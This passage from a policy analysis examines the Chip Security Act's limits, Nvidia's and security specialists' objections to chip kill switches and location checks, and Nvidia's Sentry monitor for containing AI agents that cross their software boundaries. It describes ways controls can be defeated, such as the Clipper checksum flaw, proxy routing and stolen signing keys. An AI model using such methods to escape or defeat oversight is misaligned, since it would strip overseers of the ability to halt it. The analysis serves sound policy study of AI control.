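The Act's territorial limits matter more for a domestic halt than its kill-switch clause. The duty in the House's June amendment applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers "to or within a foreign country", so it doesn't cover a chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Texas. Under the rule of construction, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to apply its requirements to chips in the United States.

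That sentence has the same form as the one on kill switches, so it does not amount to a ban either. This makes little difference here, because the amendment gives the Secretary no power to require mechanisms on domestic chips. Manufacturers might find it simpler to put the same firmware on every chip they sell, in which case some American data centres would also have location checks. The Secretary would still have the power to verify the location only of chips that had left the country.

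This leaves most of the relevant hardware outside the Act, because the United States has received most of the computing power added in recent years. An American developer could train a dangerous model domestically on 100,000 chips without using any that the Act covers.

The Act covers more chips abroad but gives officials no way to stop them. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could comply by attesting that it still had secure control of its chips. A Malaysian company that had bought its chips lawfully could pass every location check while running a model that officials wanted to halt. The amendment also leaves out ordinary central processors, switches that route traffic between machines, and chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

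The record-keeping provision may be the most useful part for a halt. The Secretary could keep a list of exported chips with the location and current user of each, which would help officials find the hardware behind a model. Rehman argues that the list, which is still optional in the June text, should be compulsory, partly because inspectors could later use it to verify an AI treaty.

Other measures from 2026 target AI systems rather than exported chips. They include the AI Kill Switch Act of July, S. 5417 in the Senate, and California's executive order of September 18. A law about systems can apply where the Chip Security Act does not, because a government can order a developer or data-centre operator to stop a model without any special feature in the hardware. That could work for a training run in Texas if the operator obeys. It would do much less about an operator who refuses or a copy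 running abroad, and a licence built into the chip would be most useful in those cases.

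## Why do Nvidia and security specialists object, and what do supporters answer?

Nvidia rejects any control that would let an outsider disable its GPUs, but enforcing a halt on an unwilling operator would require one. Security specialists warn that such a control could also fail or be used by the wrong people. Several of their objections also apply, though less strongly, to location checks, which Nvidia now requires from some customers.

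### Nvidia's 2025 position

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a GPU Nvidia had designed for China to stay within US export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia had to convince Beijing that its chips had no hidden controls while also persuading Washington not to require them.

Five days later, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post by its chief security officer, David Reber. Reber mainly argues that a kill switch would create a single point of failure. Good security relies on "defense in depth", several layers of protection arranged so that no one flaw can bring down a system, but whoever gained control of a kill switch could shut the chip down regardless of its other protections. When researchers found Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary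 processors, governments and companies hurried to remove them, whereas a kill-switch mandate would have companies build in a weakness on purpose.

Some supporters compare a kill switch to the features that let people find or wipe a lost phone. Reber replies that those features are optional software under the user's control, whereas a chip's owner could not remove a hardwired switch. He compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold.

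Part of Reber's post objects to secret controls, which would disable GPUs "without user knowledge and consent". A usage licence like the one CNAS proposed would be public, so buyers would know about it in advance. The objection about consent is harder to answer, because a halt order matters most when the operator does not agree to it. Anyone who requires user consent, as Reber does, therefore has to reject even a perfectly secure kill switch.

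A kill switch would greatly increase a danger that already exists with chips that accept only signed firmware. A thief with the manufacturer's signing key could write firmware that stops these chips, but would still have to get it installed on each machine. A remote shutdown command would reach every connected chip without the owners' help.

### The Clipper chip

Reber and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which criticised the May 2025 version of the Chip Security Act, both cite the Clipper chip as a warning. The National Security Agency introduced it in 1993 to encrypt voice and data communications. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government planned to split a copy of that key between two agencies. Every encrypted call carried a Law Enforcement Access Field, a block of data that would let officials identify the chip, retrieve its key and listen in.

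In 1994, AT&T researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users make encrypted calls that officials could not decrypt through the backdoor. The receiving chip checked the access field with a checksum of only 16 bits, so a user could try random fields until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says the flaw allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor, which is nearly the opposite of what Blaze found.

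Clipper is therefore better evidence that users can escape a government control than that outsiders can hijack one. An operator who intends to defy a halt has a strong reason to look for such a flaw. Clipper also failed commercially, with only one phone on the market ever including it.

### Stolen keys and compromised servers

Reber calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers could use the switches to make all American chips useless and shut down surrounding systems. The potential damage depends on the type of control and which part of it an attacker takes over.

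| What the attacker takes over | What the attacker could do | Would chips stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Server that checks locations | Learn roughly where chips are, or record false locations | No |
| Key that signs usage licences | License any chip, so that a halt fails | No |
| Server that issues licences | Withhold renewals | Yes, as licences expire |
| Key that signs shutdown commands | Order every connected chip to stop | Yes, at once |

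Supporters can answer the worst of these cases by choosing licences over shutdown commands. Owners would notice failed renewals, and if their licences lasted for days, they could get new ones by another route. If each licence needed signatures from several governments, a thief would also have to steal several keys.

Someone who stole the private key used to sign licences could still defeat the control. In Petrie's embedded off-switch, the public key used to check licences is built permanently into the silicon, so nobody could replace it on chips already in use. Unless the designers had included spare keys, every chip of that generation would accept licences signed with the stolen key for as long as the chip worked.

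A January 2024 RAND report, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy also criticises, proposed another control that could work without remote commands. Its "fixed set" mechanism would limit the number or kinds of chips that each chip can communicate with, so an owner could not build a cluster larger than the manufacturer allowed. If the manufacturer made the limit permanent, a hacker could not use it to switch off a data centre, but a government could not do so in an emergency either.

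Location checks carry less risk, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy fears that attackers could find out where armed forces and infrastructure operators keep their chips, or exploit a flaw in the checking mechanism to break into the chip. The possibility of such a flaw is a reason to keep the mechanism simple and separate from the functions that control the chip.

Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist, adds in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that owners could route location signals through proxy networks. This objection holds for chips that merely report their own position, but a proxy does not defeat a timing check, because it only adds delay.

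### Flaws that nobody can patch

The security engineer Chris Rohlf (2024) reviewed the CNAS and RAND proposals and concluded that policymakers should expect an adversary to find and exploit any flaw in them. A state could buy large numbers of chips, extract their firmware and search it for mistakes. It could also steal the source code or break into the engineers' devices. CNAS had cited the iPhone's security hardware as a success, and Rohlf agrees that it has largely held up. But a state trying to escape export controls would spend far more than anyone has spent to unlock an iPhone.

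Rohlf judges a design by whether the time and money needed to defeat it rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. A design with a software flaw fails this test, because a method that unlocks one chip will unlock all of them with almost no extra effort. A design passes if the attacker has to use special equipment to extract a different key from each chip. If each chip took a day in the laboratory, a team with ten workbenches would need almost three years to unlock 10,000.

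CNAS proposed compulsory updates to deal with software flaws. These protect owners who want protection but do little about chips in an adversary's hands, since someone who has already bypassed the licence check can ignore the update too.

Petrie's off-switch comes close to meeting Rohlf's test, because an attacker would have to physically disable its circuits on every chip. But the circuits all share one design, so a logical error in it would affect every copy, and no update could repair the silicon. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy similarly argues that older chips could keep their vulnerabilities long after the rules had changed, and that security teams already struggle with products that manufacturers no longer support.

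Designers therefore have to choose between firmware, which is easier to attack, and hardware, which is harder to repair. The small size of Petrie's circuits helps, because engineers can test 40,000 transistors much more thoroughly than a whole GPU.

Rohlf is writing about export controls on China, but a halt would often have to be enforced against weaker opponents than China. An American cloud company that defied an order, for example, would have to find a bypass within days, and its staff would risk prosecution. A control that a state could defeat after a year's work might well stop that company.

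### Hospitals and other essential services

Reber lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems and self-driving cars among the machines that contain Nvidia GPUs. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that disabling chips in health care or critical infrastructure could lead to deaths if those systems lacked proper backups. A faulty licence server could disable chips even without an attack. A location check avoids this risk if it is designed to leave the chip running when the check fails.

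Supporters can reply that they mainly want controls on data-centre chips. This should spare the GPU inside a scanner or a car, but not hospital software that runs in a data centre.

The authority could keep renewing licences for the hospital's chips during a halt if it knew which chips the hospital was using. That could be difficult in a shared cloud, where the same chip might process scans in the morning and run an AI agent in the afternoon. Slowing chips down instead of disabling them would not help the hospital much. At 1% of normal performance, a scan that took ten seconds to process would take nearly 17 minutes.

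The danger is smallest when officials want to stop a known training run, because the chips are all doing one job and no patient's care depends on them. If officials cannot find a copied model and have to disable chips across a whole region, the danger is at its greatest.

### Misuse by whoever holds the key

In Reber's parking-brake comparison, the dealer might "decide you shouldn't be driving", so the objection is also about the power a kill switch gives whoever controls it. A government with a kill switch could threaten a foreign country's data centres during a trade dispute, or close down a domestic company it disliked.

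Governments can already order companies on their own territory to stop, subject to review by their own courts. Remote disablement would extend that power to chips in other countries, whose courts might have no say. Location records could also be abused, but a government that had only those records would still need another way to stop the chips.

Aarne and Petrie reply that several governments should have to approve any change to the rules. This would prevent one country from imposing new restrictions on the others, but it would give less protection to a company that all the signatories want to stop. To protect such a company, the law would have to specify who may order a halt, on what evidence and with what right of appeal. A bill that required usage licences would need such rules, which the Chip Security Act lacks.

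### Foreign trust and sales

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects the mechanisms to need extra components and power, and to slow chips slightly. These drawbacks, along with worries about privacy and control of data, could push foreign buyers towards Chinese suppliers. The H20 dispute makes the concern about trust more credible. China questioned Nvidia about a chip that Nvidia says had no backdoor. A real kill switch would give foreign governments a reason to ask the same questions.

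The performance loss looks small, at least in theory, because Petrie's circuits would take up so little of the chip. CNAS proposed looser export rules for chips with secure controls, which could help sales by attracting buyers who cannot get the chips today. But a company in an allied country that can already buy them would take on the risk of a foreign shutdown and get nothing in return.

CSIS's *Trusted Chips*, by Andreas Schumacher, covers the wider push for "trusted" semiconductors. It points out that security features cost money and are not technically feasible for many kinds of semiconductor, such as sensors and power components. The technical objection hardly applies to AI chips, which are processors and can carry these features.

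Schumacher asks a more useful question: how much certainty does a policy need? He suggests that an export control agency might be satisfied with 95% compliance. But if a halt covered a million chips and 5% kept running, those 50,000 chips could run more than 3,000 copies of a model that needed 16 chips per copy.

### From opposition to Fleet Intelligence

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also opposed tracking. In March 2026 it called the Chip Security Act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the quotation from a November MIT Technology Review report. This objection is less persuasive against the bill as a whole once companies can comply through inspections or attestations instead of a "ping" check.

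Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had been much more positive in private, reacting to talk of technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". He said the company never put anything in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

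Foster has an interest in showing that the bill is workable, but the account became more believable on November 30, when Nvidia announced a requirement for overseas "neoclouds", companies that rent out GPU capacity. They would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which customers use to prove the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the tool as combining server data with communication delays, so it appears to use some form of timing check.

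Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, comparable to the number OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra alone. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. Bloomberg described the overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, as cited in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Nvidia made the announcement the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, began answering questions from Congress about smuggling. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang 2026), he presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, but said that "no company alone can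 stop smuggling".

The new rule is partly consistent with Reber's 2025 post, because Fleet Intelligence identifies and locates chips and Nvidia has not described it as a way to disable them. The rule fits less well with Reber's defence of optional software, because a neocloud must now use the tool to meet Nvidia's terms.

Foster next plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America. A chip could not connect until its licence was verified, so the bill would directly test Nvidia's position on disablement. Nvidia's reported private assurance was about tracking, so it is little evidence of whether the company could build such a licence or would accept one.

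### Sentry, Nvidia's "kill switch" for AI agents

In September 2026 Nvidia announced a product that newspapers called a kill switch. *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) describes a platform with two layers. The first, OpenShell, is open-source software that isolates each AI agent and controls which files, networks, tools and credentials it can use. An agent starts with no permissions and receives only those that a policy grants.

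The second layer, Sentry, monitors the agent's activity from Nvidia's BlueField-4 data processing units, which are separate from the processor running the agent. Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine and stop the agent within milliseconds if it tries to cross its software boundary. Because the controls sit outside the agent, a user cannot turn them off by prompting the agent.

Sentry stops an agent but leaves the chip working. Nvidia offers the platform to companies that deploy agents, which would presumably set the policies for their own systems. If so, Sentry does not conflict with the 2025 post, in which Reber objected to controls imposed on a chip's owner. It is also not the kind of kill switch an enforced halt would need, because no outsider can use it to disable the chip.

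Sentry could still help a company contain an agent that broke out of its software limits, because an independent processor could act much faster than a person. It would not stop a company that wanted the agent to continue, because that company could loosen the policy or use machines without Sentry. For Sentry to enforce a halt, Nvidia would have to give an outside authority control of the policies and prevent the owner from changing them, which is the kind of arrangement Reber ruled out.
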